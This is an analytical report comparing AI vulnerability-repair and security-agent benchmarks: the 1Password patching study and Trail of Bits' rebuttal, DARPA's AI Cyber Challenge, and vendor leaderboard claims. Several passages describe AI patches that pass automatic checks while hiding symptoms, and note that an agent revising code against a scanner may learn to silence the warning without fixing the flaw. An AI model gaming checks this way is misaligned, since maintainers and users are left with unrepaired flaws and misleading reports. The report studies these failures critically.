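The models had to repair six serious vulnerabilities in open-source software: the Linux kernel, Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging program ActiveMQ, the developer toolkit Spring AI and Google's coding agent Gemini CLI. All six became public between March 26 and May 12, 2026, so the models had probably not seen the fixes in training. The researchers chose only vulnerabilities whose official fixes spanned several files, functions or code paths.

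The agents worked in three modes. They wrote a patch in one go, revised it with the help of an automated check, or explored freely. Each vulnerability also had nine prompts, which differed in style and in how complete and correct their information was. With 20 attempts at every combination, the total was

2 models × 6 vulnerabilities × 3 modes × 9 prompts × 20 attempts = 6,480 patches

The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the agent appeared to have looked for the official fix, which left 6,080.

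A patch counted as a success only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and made no erroneous changes to the program's behaviour. Both models graded every patch, including their own, and the published figures average their verdicts, so a patch that only one model judged successful counts as half a success.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), a summary of the study, gives these results:

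| Outcome | Share of the 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability with no erroneous changes | 26.0% |
| Fixed the vulnerability but wrongly changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

A patch in the second row might, for example, reject valid input along with malicious input. Even the successful patches were often fragile. More than a third of those in the first two rows blocked the route to the dangerous code without removing it. In Spring AI, an attacker could send text that the program ran as a command. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the text, but a proper fix would have replaced the component that ran it with a restricted one.

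### One study, several headlines

News reports used different parts of this table. Tarre (2026), in *AI patches fail to fix flaws, 1Password study finds*, leads with the 53.9%. The headline of a Japanese news story by Yamashita (2026) calls three out of four AI patches defective, which counts everything except the 26.0%. Both figures are out of 6,080, but the second also includes patches that fixed the flaw but damaged something else.

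CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* gives an overall success rate of 47%, which it describes as fully patching the vulnerability without new problems. The study's figure for that outcome is 26.0%. The nearest sum in the study is 46.1%, which combines the first two rows and so includes patches that wrongly changed the program's behaviour. CyberScoop does not explain the 47%.

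Descriptions of the study also tended to omit the word "complex." 1Password's own research page, *Closing the gap between assumption and reality*, states that 54% of "AI-generated patches" fail or add a vulnerability, as if the figure applied to AI patches in general.

### Trail of Bits' objections to the design

In *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading* (September 2026), Trail of Bits argues that four choices make the 26% a poor guide to ordinary repair work:

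- The researchers picked vulnerabilities that were hard to fix.
- Two of the nine prompts told the agent to apply the wrong fix. They account for 22% of the data.
- One mode, with 36% of the data, did not let the agent build or run any code.
- The models ran at default reasoning settings, medium for GPT-5.5 and high for Opus 4.8. Neither ran at its highest setting.

The choice of vulnerabilities is probably the most important of these. The clean-fix rate ranged from 3% on one vulnerability to 60% on another, so the average depends heavily on which six the study used. Trail of Bits puts the standard error of the average at about nine percentage points. Another six vulnerabilities of similar difficulty could easily have given an average of 17% or 35%. Thousands of attempts at the same six vulnerabilities do little to reduce this uncertainty.

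The misleading prompts had a smaller effect than their prominence in the dispute suggests. 1Password reports that agents with incorrect information produced clean fixes 15% of the time. If this figure refers to the same two prompts, the rate for the other seven was about

(26% − 0.22 × 15%) / 0.78 = 29%

Dropping the bad advice would therefore have raised the headline figure by only about three points. 1Password gives a similar figure, 31%, for agents that received only correct guidance. But flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile blog post about the August paper, quotes a fix rate of 65.0% with correct guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance. The 65.0% may come from a narrower set of prompts or include fixes with side effects. If it counts only fixes without side effects, correct guidance matters far more than the 31% suggests.

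There is a case for including bad advice and restricted tools, since real developers sometimes misdiagnose a bug or can't give an agent a working test environment. 1Password says it was modelling plausible constraints like these. But nobody knows how often they occur, and the average gives them whatever weight the researchers chose. Separate results for each condition would be more useful than a single average.

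### From 26% to 86%

Trail of Bits calculated its own figure using only the trials in which the agent could run code and was not told to apply a wrong fix. It found that 2,634 of the 3,067 patches from those trials (86%) blocked the supplied exploit, but added that blocking the exploit "does not establish a complete repair".

| | 1Password's 26% | Trail of Bits' 86% |
|---|---|---|
| Patches counted | 6,080 | 3,067 |
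| Prompts with the wrong fix | Included | Excluded |
| Trials without testing | Included | Excluded |
| Attempts that looked up the official fix | Excluded | Excluded |
| Meaning of success | All known exploit paths closed, with no erroneous changes | The supplied exploit no longer works |
| Basis of the verdict | Two AI graders | Recorded exploit tests |

The reanalysis changed both the sample and the definition of success. In the whole study, the equivalent of about 1,580 patches counted as clean fixes (26.0% of 6,080). Even if all of them were among the 3,067 patches in the reanalysis, the clean-fix rate in that group would be only 52%. The weaker definition of success must therefore account for at least 34 of the 60 percentage points between the two headline figures.

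The instructions also affected both figures. Agents that had the exploit were told to stop once their patch defeated it, but the graders then looked for other vulnerable paths. Trail of Bits reasonably objects that this penalised agents for following instructions. The same rule helped produce the 86%, because some agents could keep revising their patch until it passed the test used for that figure.

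PatchBench showed the same kind of gap. On average, 83% of patches stopped the PoC, but 45% passed every check. In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, Wheeler discusses PatchBench alongside the two disputed figures. Wheeler calls the 86% far too generous as a repair rate and notes that the 26% applies only to complex vulnerabilities, a limit that the study stated but news summaries often left out.

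### Errors in the grading

Trail of Bits also disputes the AI graders' verdicts, mostly with evidence from the paper. The models graded their own work, and human reviewers who checked a sample of patches chose the same outcome, out of five, in only 65.9% of cases. The reviewers agreed with the models more often on whether a patch had fixed the original bug (87.7%) than on whether it had introduced a new one (70.5%). The two AI graders also disagreed with each other on 36.8% of patches.

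These errors do not necessarily make the 26% too low, because the largest one of known size favoured the models. The official Linux fix used as a reference had an off-by-one error (counting one too many or too few), and 248 of the AI patches repeated it. The graders caught it in only 24. The other 224 are 3.7% of all the patches, so if the graders called every one of them clean, the true rate would be about 22%.

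The graders also passed many Chrome patches that only moved the flaw to another part of the code. According to flyingpenguin, about 40% of the Chrome patches with the correct overall design had this problem.

Trail of Bits also found that 8% of the ActiveMQ verdicts wrongly penalised the models for a change in behaviour that the fix required. ActiveMQ was one of six vulnerabilities, so this affects about 1.3% of all verdicts. Overall, the known grading errors probably made the models look slightly better than they were, but unmeasured errors could change this.

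*FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) criticises 1Password's paper for citing only 19 sources, claiming that there is very little prior work and leaving out Meta's AutoPatchBench. It also objects to the paper's use of "peer review" for comments from three people in the industry. Hussain called for a correction or a retraction. These faults are a reason to read the paper with more suspicion, but they do not establish the correct repair rate.

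### How often people get it wrong

The 1Password study did not measure how often people's patches fail, which would help readers interpret the failure rate for AI. Trail of Bits measured this in its consulting work by reviewing the first fixes that its clients' developers had submitted for 2,265 vulnerabilities. It found that 283 of them (12.5%) did not fully resolve the problem.

This does not show that people repair vulnerabilities better than AI. The developers knew their own software and had detailed reports from the consultants, and the vulnerabilities were not chosen because they needed complex fixes. Trail of Bits accepts that a direct comparison would need to give people and AI the same tasks and conditions.

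The company's other evidence comes from Patch the Planet, a joint project with OpenAI in which agents write patches for open-source software and engineers direct and check the work. By mid-September, maintainers had merged 126 of its submissions, 91 of them with no security-related revision, and closed another 60. They closed most of the 60 because other work had replaced them or for reasons of policy or scope, and rejected only four on explicit technical grounds. In October, Trail of Bits reported that a fuller review of more than 130 merged patches had confirmed 21 regressions, where a patch broke something that used to work. None broke a security protection. These results come from agents and engineers working together, so they don't contradict a low success rate for agents alone.

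One Patch the Planet submission was also a case study in 1Password's paper. An agent had written a patch for a memory error in freenginx, a web server. The patch left one vulnerable path open and added a new crash. Trail of Bits concedes the criticism is correct, but points out that the human maintainer's fix closed all three vulnerable paths and introduced the same crash, which the paper also reports.

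### 1Password's response

1Password responded by revising its summary and updating the paper on October 26, 2026. According to Yamashita, the paper's title now specifies "complex, novel vulnerabilities". The revised summary states that the 26% comes from prompts of mixed accuracy and gives separate figures for correct and incorrect guidance. In it, 1Password acknowledges feedback that the chosen constraints may have limited what the agents could produce, and proposes testing whether stronger verification would change the results. The headline figure is still 26.0%, and the summary does not mention Trail of Bits or the 86%.

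The change to the hypothesis is harder to explain. The August paper predicted that the models would fail, or add new vulnerabilities, more than 30% of the time. The revised summary gives the hypothesis as a success rate above 67%. The prediction changed from frequent failure to success in most cases, so the same result confirms one version and refutes the other.

### Common ground and commercial interests

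Both sides accept that a patch can block the known exploit without repairing the flaw, that results varied greatly between the six vulnerabilities, and that someone has to check an agent's patches. They disagree mainly about what to advise. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to cause or hide problems than to fix vulnerabilities. They also argue, in a passage that Wheeler quotes, that a reviewer who understands a flaw well enough to judge a patch could usually have written one. Trail of Bits worries that such warnings will lead defenders to leave repairable vulnerabilities unpatched.

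Both organisations have a stake in the dispute. 1Password sells security software and used the study to launch a research unit. Trail of Bits sells security reviews, and its partnership with OpenAI, announced in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), depends on AI-written patches being useful. The paper had also criticised one of Trail of Bits' patches, so the company was defending its own work. According to Hussain, who used to work at Trail of Bits, the company was the most recent former employer of all three of the paper's authors.

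Readers can nevertheless check much of the argument, because 1Password released its testing software and all 6,480 patches, including the 400 it had excluded. Trail of Bits needed this data to calculate the 86%. Anyone could use the same data to calculate the clean-fix rate among the 3,067 patches. That would separate the effect of the working conditions from that of the definition, although the result would still depend on the AI graders' verdicts.

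## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge as a neutral test of repair

Competitors in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) could not choose which patches to count, as each side did in the 1Password dispute. Organisers working for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) planted vulnerabilities in open-source projects, ran seven systems with equal budgets and graded the patches. DARPA sold none of the systems, so the final, held in the summer of 2025, meets the definition of a neutral evaluation. The competitors set up their own systems in advance, so they could not blame a low score on a tester's poor configuration.

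### What the systems had to do

The main accounts of the final are DARPA's own documents and an academic review by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*. The review's writers include competitors from the final and staff of Kudu Dynamics, one of the organisers.

The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. To avoid contamination, they wrote most of them by hand, using old flaws as models. The 48 scored challenges came from 24 projects, including the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. Eight challenges had no planted flaw, but a system could also score by finding real flaws that nobody had reported.

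In some challenges, each system had 12 hours to search a whole project. In others, it had six hours to find flaws that a particular code change had introduced or exposed. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The final lasted about 143 hours, during which the teams could not touch their systems. The systems had no general internet access and could reach only the approved models and whatever they needed to build the software.

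A system could submit four things:

- a PoC, which DARPA calls a "proof of vulnerability"
- a patch, with or without a PoC
- a verdict on whether a bug report from the organisers was correct
- a "bundle", which links a PoC, a patch or a bug report that concern the same flaw

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets out how the organisers graded a patch:

1. They applied the patch and built the program.
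2. They ran the available tests of its normal features, including any they had written themselves.
3. They ran every PoC for the flaw, from all seven teams and from the organisers. The patch had to stop all of them.
4. They reviewed the patches again after the round. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on Team Atlanta's patching agents, this included checking by hand that the patches were correct.

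The third step is stricter than PoC-only grading, but how much stricter depends on how many PoCs the teams and organisers produced. If only one team found a previously unknown flaw, there might be only one PoC to run. The rules also banned patches that hide a flaw, such as deleting every command that frees memory to stop a program from freeing the same memory twice.

### How the points worked

Patches earned the most points because they help developers most. The value of a submission fell steadily to half by the deadline, according to a time factor:

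T = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time)

| Submission | Points if correct | Effect of a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| PoC | 2 × T | No extra points and no penalty |
| Patch | 6 × T | No extra points, and counts as inaccurate |
| Verdict on a bug report | 1 × T | Only the last verdict scores, and earlier ones count as inaccurate |
| Bundle | Half the points of its PoC and patch, plus up to 3 for a matching bug report | Counts as inaccurate |

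A bundle with a wrong link lost points instead of gaining them. The organisers then multiplied the total for each challenge by

1 − (1 − r)^4

where r is the share of submissions that were accurate. A patch that failed the tests of normal features earned nothing but did not lower r, because developers would usually catch it with their own tests.

Suppose a system submits a PoC three hours into a 12-hour challenge and a patch after six hours. The time factors are 0.875 and 0.75, so the PoC earns 1.75 points and the patch 4.5. Linking them correctly in a bundle adds half their sum, 3.125, for a total of 9.375. If the system also submits three useless patches, only three of its six submissions are accurate. The multiplier is then 1 − 0.5^4, or 0.9375, and the score falls to about 8.8. A wrong link would lower the score much more. If the patch fixed a different flaw from the one in the PoC, the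 bundle would subtract 3.125 points, leaving a score of about 3.1 even without the useless patches.

The accuracy rule was lenient. A maintainer who had to read three useless patches for each good one would probably want a penalty larger than 6%.

### Results of the final

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The 68% is a share of all 63 vulnerabilities, although the page describes it as a share of those found. The systems patched 80% of the vulnerabilities they found. Some sources give lower figures of 77% and 61% because DARPA initially reported 70 planted vulnerabilities.

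At the 2024 semifinal, the teams had found 37% and patched 25%. Better technology explains only part of the rise, since the semifinal used different projects and accepted a patch only for a flaw the same system had already found.

No single system came close to patching 43 planted flaws. The table shows each team's results, with the number of accepted submissions calculated from the accuracy rates reported by Zhang and colleagues. That number includes submissions for real flaws as well as planted ones.

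| Team | Score | PoCs accepted | Patches accepted | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 of 43 | 31 of 37 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 of 31 | 19 of 24 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 of 55 | 20 of 63 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 of 35 | 14 of 60 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 of 31 | 11 of 11 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 of 45 | 3 of 4 | $39,800 |
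| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | $7,800 |

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won $4 million. Trail of Bits came second because Theori lost 16.3 points to an accuracy penalty, without which Theori would have finished about seven points ahead. Theori still came third, although fewer than a third of its patches were accepted. Most of its wrong submissions came in bursts on a few challenges, and the accuracy multiplier applied to each challenge separately, so those errors didn't lower its scores on the others.

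Shellphish had every counted patch accepted, but submitted only 11. Its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes and waited at least an hour before choosing which patches to submit. Zhang and colleagues partly credit this filtering for the acceptance rate, but think Shellphish may also have patched an easier mix of flaws.

#### Scores that reflect crashes and lost submissions

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams to reliability rather than skill at finding or repairing flaws. One Wireshark challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space, and the performance of both Trail of Bits and Theori dropped at around the time it arrived. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug found nearly as many flaws as the winner but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in the code that submitted patches. Team Atlanta's system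 also failed silently on every challenge based on Apache POI, a Java library for office documents.

The final score is a poor measure of how well a system writes patches because it also depends on reliability, which matters to anyone who wants to leave a remediation agent running unattended. In later laboratory tests, two simpler agents repaired nine planted flaws that no finalist had repaired in the competition, but could not repair 16 that the finalists had.

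#### Real vulnerabilities and the cost of a success

The systems also found real vulnerabilities that the organisers had not planted. DARPA reported 18, of which the teams patched 11. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* lists all 11 patches under Java, although six of the 18 vulnerabilities were in C. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real vulnerabilities and 12 patches, but do not explain why their figures differ from DARPA's.

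DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per competition task and compares it with bug bounties, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney's slides define a task as one successful proof of concept, patch, verdict or bundle, so $152 is not the cost of repairing a vulnerability.

The $152 average is also hard to reproduce. Carney puts total spending at $359,000. Based on Zhang and colleagues' data, about 430 submissions of all kinds were accepted, at an average cost of roughly $830. An average of $152 would require about 2,400 successes. DARPA may have counted duplicate PoCs, since Lacrosse alone produced more than 1,200 for one flaw. Dividing the total by the 99 accepted patches gives about $3,600 per patch, which includes the cost of finding the flaws and everything else the systems did. None of these figures includes development costs.

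### Wrong patches that passed every automatic check

Zhang and colleagues tested the two simpler agents, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval (one of the patching agents inside Team Atlanta's system), on the same 63 planted flaws. Claude Code produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but people who read them judged 20 (38%) to be wrong. They judged 26 (46%) of MultiRetrieval's 57 passing patches to be wrong.

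Some of these patches damaged the program in ways its tests did not cover. In the image library libavif, one patch stopped the crash but miscoloured pixels at the edge of the picture. In a Java library for compressed archives, another patch was supposed to check that links inside an archive did not point outside the target folder, but it rewrote the links to do so.

Shen and colleagues cite this review in their PatchBench paper for the claim that 16% to 38% of patches from Team Atlanta and Claude Code were wrong despite passing all automatic checks. Only the 38% comes from manually reviewing patches that had passed those checks. The 16% is the share of Team Atlanta's patches that the competition counted as inaccurate (6 of 37), and a patch could be inaccurate simply because it did not compile or did not stop any known crash. The confusion starts in the review, which compares the two kinds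 of figure as if both measured the same error. The range also leaves out MultiRetrieval's 46%.

### Ten newer agents on the same flaws

In February 2026, members of the winning team, Team Atlanta, repeated the experiment with newer tools. Their paper, *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), tests ten combinations of four harnesses (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Copilot) and five models. Each agent received the project, an input that crashed it and the crash log. If a patch failed to build, broke a test or did not stop the crash, the agent saw the error and could try again, up to a total of three attempts per flaw. The researchers then reviewed the patches by hand.

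| Agents | Correct patches, out of 63 | Share of passing patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the earlier review | 33 (52%) | About 62% |
| Weakest combination in 2026 | About 36 (57%) | About 60% |
| Best combinations in 2026 | About 45 (71%) | About 80% |

At those rates, the best agents' patches passed the automatic checks on about 56 of the 63 flaws, so automatic grading alone would have scored them at nearly 90% instead of 71%.

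The reviewers found 145 wrong patches that had passed the checks. Most often, in 55 cases, the patch changed the program's normal behaviour. In 38 cases it hid the symptom without fixing the cause, and in 28 it added a check that was too weak. One planted flaw was a variant of a vulnerability in Log4j, a Java logging library whose lookup feature let attackers load outside code. Many agents restricted the feature to certain protocols, but the reviewers considered switching it off the only correct fix. The reviewers disagreed about only four patches.

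Team Atlanta concludes that the model mattered more than the harness. Copilot did slightly better than Claude Code when both ran Claude Opus 4.6, and slightly better than Codex CLI when both ran GPT-5.3 Codex. But each combination ran only once, and the differences between harnesses were usually just a few patches, so chance could explain them.

To improve the results, the researchers also had another agent choose from several patches that had all passed the automatic checks, without telling it which were correct. On flaws where at least one candidate was wrong, its choices were almost always better than any single agent's patches, and never worse. Three candidates worked best on average, and adding more rarely helped. Generating several patches can therefore be useful even when no test can identify the correct one.

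Although the winning team was not ranking its own competition system, it was not a disinterested tester. Its members chose the agents, ran them and judged the patches, using flaws they already knew from the competition. They also publish a free platform that includes the patch-choosing method. The detailed results had not yet been released when the post appeared, so outsiders could not check the verdicts, though the delay reduced the risk of contamination.

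### Limits as a test of remediation products

The competition is over, and the systems it scored used models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each system had one scored run, so the results do not show how much the ranking would vary between runs. DARPA then offered the finalists up to $200,000 each for finding and fixing vulnerabilities in important software. They had found 83 by the time the programme ended in March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The teams proposed which projects to work on, so these results cannot be compared in the way that scores from the final can.

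The final also covered only part of a remediation agent's work. Every flaw was in C or Java, so the competition did not include flaws in the many web applications written in Python, PHP or JavaScript. Each flaw also had to cause a crash through a test program supplied with the challenge. Patches could change only C or Java code, so the competition did not test repairs that update a dependency or correct a configuration.

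Commercial remediation products did not take part. Trail of Bits and Theori are companies, but they entered systems built for the competition. The rules required every team to release its system as open source, including any custom models, which would discourage a vendor from entering a product it sells. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the systems could spend hundreds of dollars on each challenge, while a small development team may need something cheap that runs on one machine.

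## Results that vendors report about their own products

No contest like DARPA's exists for commercial products, so buyers mostly have to rely on vendors' own figures. Even an accurate figure can be useless for comparing two products, because each vendor chooses its own test conditions.

### The CyberGym leaderboard

In August 2026, TrendAI announced the top score on CyberGym, 97%, or about 1,460 of the 1,507 tasks. It calls its system an "exploit-remediation engine", but CyberGym's tasks only require an input that crashes a program, so the score does not measure remediation. A TrendAI executive spoke of "CyberGym's validation" in a press release (*TrendAI™ Ranks First on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark*, LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), but TrendAI ran the test itself, using tasks and a grading program written by Berkeley researchers.

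Under the public instructions from Wang and colleagues, whoever tests an agent also runs the server that receives its PoCs and the script that checks them. The instructions do not mention the Berkeley group repeating the run. Anyone with both versions of a program can easily verify a crash by running the PoC on them. But a PoC does not show how many attempts the agent made, what other information it had or whether a person helped. The leaderboard has a column for the number of attempts, and Wang and colleagues count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds.

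TrendAI's *Ranked First on CyberGym* gives some of the missing conditions. The system used seven models from four providers, with no human in the loop, and model fees totaled about $6,000 over 60 rounds of development. It solved 30% of the tasks without any language model, by fuzzing from inputs that had triggered related bugs. TrendAI has more than 15,500 such inputs and adds to its records after every success or failure. The company does not say whether these inputs include any for CyberGym's own bugs, which are public.

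Customers benefit from a system that learns from earlier work, but its score is hard to compare with the result of a single run. TrendAI estimates that an AI agent's attempt at a task costs about $6. At that rate, one attempt at each of the roughly 1,020 tasks that needed a model would cost about $6,100, slightly more than TrendAI spent in all 60 rounds. Most rounds therefore probably covered only part of the benchmark, and the 97% score may combine successes from different rounds.

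#### One Microsoft system with three scores

On July 27, 2026, Suleyman and Gallot reported in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* that Microsoft's MDASH system scored 96% on CyberGym with a new in-house model, 12 points above Claude Mythos. The news site Axios repeated the figure that day in *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers*. On August 13, Suleyman and Gallot added a clarification with scores under three different rules.

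| Rule | What counts as success | MDASH's score |
|---|---|---|
| Any crash | An input crashes the program through any flaw | 96% |
| Any of several | At least one of the agent's inputs triggers the flaw in the task | 90.4% |
| Final submission | The one input that the agent chooses triggers the flaw in the task | 86.3% |

CyberGym introduced the last rule in July. Microsoft's leaderboard score is 86.3%, and TrendAI lists Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8%, so Microsoft's lead under this rule may be only about 2.5 points.

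Switching between the second and third rules changes MDASH's score by 4.1 points, slightly more than TrendAI's lead over the second-placed system, Sangfor AI (93.2%). TrendAI counts only crashes that do not also occur in the patched program, but it does not say whether its system had to choose a single input. It also lists MDASH at 91.0% instead of 86.3%, so its ranking may mix scores from different rules.

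Microsoft's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* (2026) reports that the new model raised MDASH's score from 88.4% to 95.95%. The card omits that the second figure counts any crash. If the first counted only the intended flaws, the comparable new score is 90.4%, a rise of two points. There may have been no rise, since Georgia Tech's *Taesoo Kim in Tech Times* reports that MDASH scored 96.55% in June, before the new model came out. The clearer benefit is cost, which Microsoft says fell by half.

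The score is also for the whole system, which passes the hardest tasks to GPT-5.4. On its own in a simple harness, Microsoft's model scored 31.4% on CVE-Bench and zero on all three parts of ExploitGym.

#### What a leaderboard leaves open

Entrants on a public leaderboard all get the same tasks, but they usually choose their own harness and budget and run the test themselves. The harness alone can change a CyberGym score substantially. depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* describes a 90% improvement from a better harness, which let the agent add debugging messages to a program and see why an input had failed to crash it.

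Some leaderboards have stricter rules. Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, requires a record of every successful attempt and gives no credit for solutions the agent found online. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that the organisers once made an entrant, OB-1, resubmit its scores because it had used the wrong time limits, and that OB-1 came first again under the correct limits.

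An outside party can also run every model, as Vals AI does in a single harness with vulnerabilities newer than CyberGym's. Outsiders can rerun public models on CyberGym too. In May 2026, GPT-4.1 scored 11.6% on a copy of CyberGym hosted by the UK government, fairly close to Wang and colleagues' original result of about 9%. Reproducing TrendAI's 97% would require access to its system and its store of past exploits.

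### The XBOW challenges

XBOW sells an AI penetration-testing agent. According to *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024), the company had several penetration-testing firms write 104 new web challenges in 2024, each with a hidden flag. XBOW reports that its agent solved 85% of them in 28 minutes without human help. Five professionals had 40 hours to work on the same challenges. The best of them also solved 85%, the second-best 59%, and all five together 87.5%.

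XBOW published the challenges that November. In *XBOW validation benchmarks*, Waisman (2024) complains of inflated claims in the security industry and hopes that other companies will use the set, as many now have. The table lists the conditions each developer reports, with a dash for any that are not reported. The entries for KinoSec and BoxPwnr come from *XBOW Analysis*, a comparison by the makers of pwnkit, a rival agent.

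| Agent | Challenges solved | Information given | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 100 of 104 (96.2%) | Source code, with hints removed | – |
| FireCompass | 100 of 104, then all 104 | Running application and original description | One, then retries on the four failures |
| Penetrify | 103 or 104 of 104, depending on the mode | Running application only | – |
| Assail | 85 of 87 (97.7%) | – | – |
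| KinoSec | 96 of 104 (92.3%) | Running application, no source code | – |
| BoxPwnr | 101 of 104 (97.1%) | – | Best of several |

Shannon and FireCompass both solved 100 challenges at first, but under nearly opposite conditions. Shannon could read the source code, after its maker, Keygraph, had removed revealing comments, variable names and file names. FireCompass had the challenge descriptions but no source code. Penetrify's *Benchmark · XBOW / XBEN* reports a perfect score in the slower modes without source code or descriptions.

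Assail's 97.7% covers only the 87 challenges that its system could build and run. In 0sec (2026), a similar exclusion raises the score from 43.3% to 69.2%, because 39 of XBOW's 104 challenges would not build in their original form and the agent solved 45 of the other 65. On a repaired copy in which every challenge builds, the same agent and model reached 87.5%, counting the best of several runs. *Cyber-AutoAgent v0.1.0 Benchmark Results 7-1-25* (westonbrown, 2025) reports that an early version of another agent, Cyber-AutoAgent, scored 45.9% on 98 challenges, excluding six that failed to run. That score is not directly comparable with 0sec's 43.3%, which counts broken challenges as failures.

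XBOW's agent scored its original 85% before the challenges were public, whereas newer models may have seen the challenges, and even published solutions, in training. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5, solved only 22 of 100 private web and API tasks in November 2026. Those tasks are probably harder, since the agent must prove four stages of each attack, so the gap between this score and those on XBOW's challenges does not measure contamination. BB Arena sells practice tasks for training AI, which gives it an interest in showing that models still have much to learn.

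### Repair and detection figures

Snyk (2026), which sells security tools for developers, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on repairing 143 samples of vulnerable Python, JavaScript and Java code. Snyk's scanner had found each flaw, and a human expert had confirmed it. The model had one attempt per sample, and its repair had to pass two hidden tests, one for security and one for normal behaviour. It repaired 74.6% of the samples by itself and 85.4% with "Snyk Intelligence", which adds expert-written repairs of similar flaws to the prompt.

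The "over 14%" lift in Snyk's headline is a relative increase, equivalent to 10.8 percentage points. Snyk credits the expert repairs, but the improved version also ran in a new agent architecture, which may have contributed. Snyk does not say whether it removed repairs of the test samples, or of near-copies, from the database that supplies the examples.

The choice of samples affects the other scores too. Snyk's older model matches Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 72.4%, only when the types of flaw it did not support are excluded. With them included, it scores 54.9%. Every sample is a single file with one flaw, so the test leaves out repairs that span several files. Such repairs made the vulnerabilities in 1Password's study difficult.

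In the launch post for its repair feature, quoted in the newsletter AppSec Santa, GitHub claimed that the feature's suggestions "remediate more than two-thirds of found vulnerabilities with little or no editing". This is harder to assess because the quoted claim does not specify how many vulnerabilities GitHub counted, who judged the repairs or how much editing is "little". The two-thirds figure also excludes any vulnerabilities that the scanner missed. In its documentation, GitHub warns that suggestions can contain errors and that the system does not understand the programmer's intent.

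AppSec Santa also warns that if a scanner grades the repairs and an agent can keep changing the code until the warning disappears, the agent may learn to remove the warning without fixing the flaw. A count of repairs that developers later had to undo would help, but the newsletter could not find one from any vendor. Google, for example, reported fixing 1,072 security bugs in two Chrome releases with the help of AI agents, but did not say how many fixes failed or broke something.

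*Introducing dfbench v1* (2026) describes depthfirst's benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, a task that comes before repair. The benchmark has 253 private examples with 910 known vulnerabilities. Agents get the source code without its history and have no network access, and depthfirst removed examples that models seemed to have memorised. The company ranks its own model, dfs-large1, alongside other companies' models, mostly in its own harness.

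dfbench also counts false alarms, though only on 27 examples and only in the file that contains the known flaw. depthfirst chose popular projects and files in which nobody had reported another flaw for at least nine months, so any further finding there is probably wrong. Models that found more vulnerabilities also tended to raise more false alarms, which a test that counts only successes would miss.

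### Which figures can be compared

The table sets out the conditions behind five claims. A dash means that the published claim does not give the detail.

| | TrendAI, 97% | Snyk, 85.4% | depthfirst, dfbench | GitHub, over two-thirds | FireCompass, 100 of 104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's task | Trigger a known flaw | Repair a flaw | Find flaws | Repair a flaw | Attack a web application |
| Who wrote the tasks | Berkeley researchers | Snyk | depthfirst | – | Firms directed by XBOW |
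| Who ran the test | TrendAI | Snyk | depthfirst | – | FireCompass |
| Who or what graded it | CyberGym's program | Snyk's hidden tests | depthfirst | – | A hidden flag |
| Information given | Description, source code, past exploits | Vulnerable file, example repairs | Source code | – | Running application, description |
| Attempts | –, over 60 rounds of development | One | – | – | One |
| Human help | None | – | – | Some editing | – |
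| Budget | About $6,000 in total | – | The same for every model | – | About 19 minutes per challenge |
| Errors counted | Unsolved tasks | Failure of either test | Missed flaws and some false alarms | – | Unsolved tasks |

No two columns can be ranked against each other. Even Snyk and GitHub, which both report on repair, differ in whether a person may edit the result.

Comparisons within a column are safer. Snyk's two scores for Opus 4.6 come from the same samples and tests, so they are good evidence that Snyk's additions helped, though they don't show which ones did. dfbench supports comparisons between models in depthfirst's harness, but those results may not hold in other harnesses. TrendAI and Sangfor attempted the same CyberGym tasks, and their scores show that both systems can trigger most of these flaws. To tell which system is better, readers would also need the scoring rule, number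 of attempts and budget for each.

On XBOW's challenges, FireCompass and Penetrify tested their agents under the most similar conditions, since neither agent saw the source code. But FireCompass's agent had the challenge descriptions, and Penetrify does not state its number of attempts. Their scores of 100 and 103 or 104 would be too close to rank even under identical conditions.

#### Sampling error

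A score on a small benchmark is an estimate of how an agent would do on similar tasks. If the tasks are a random sample and the agent solves a share p of n tasks, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

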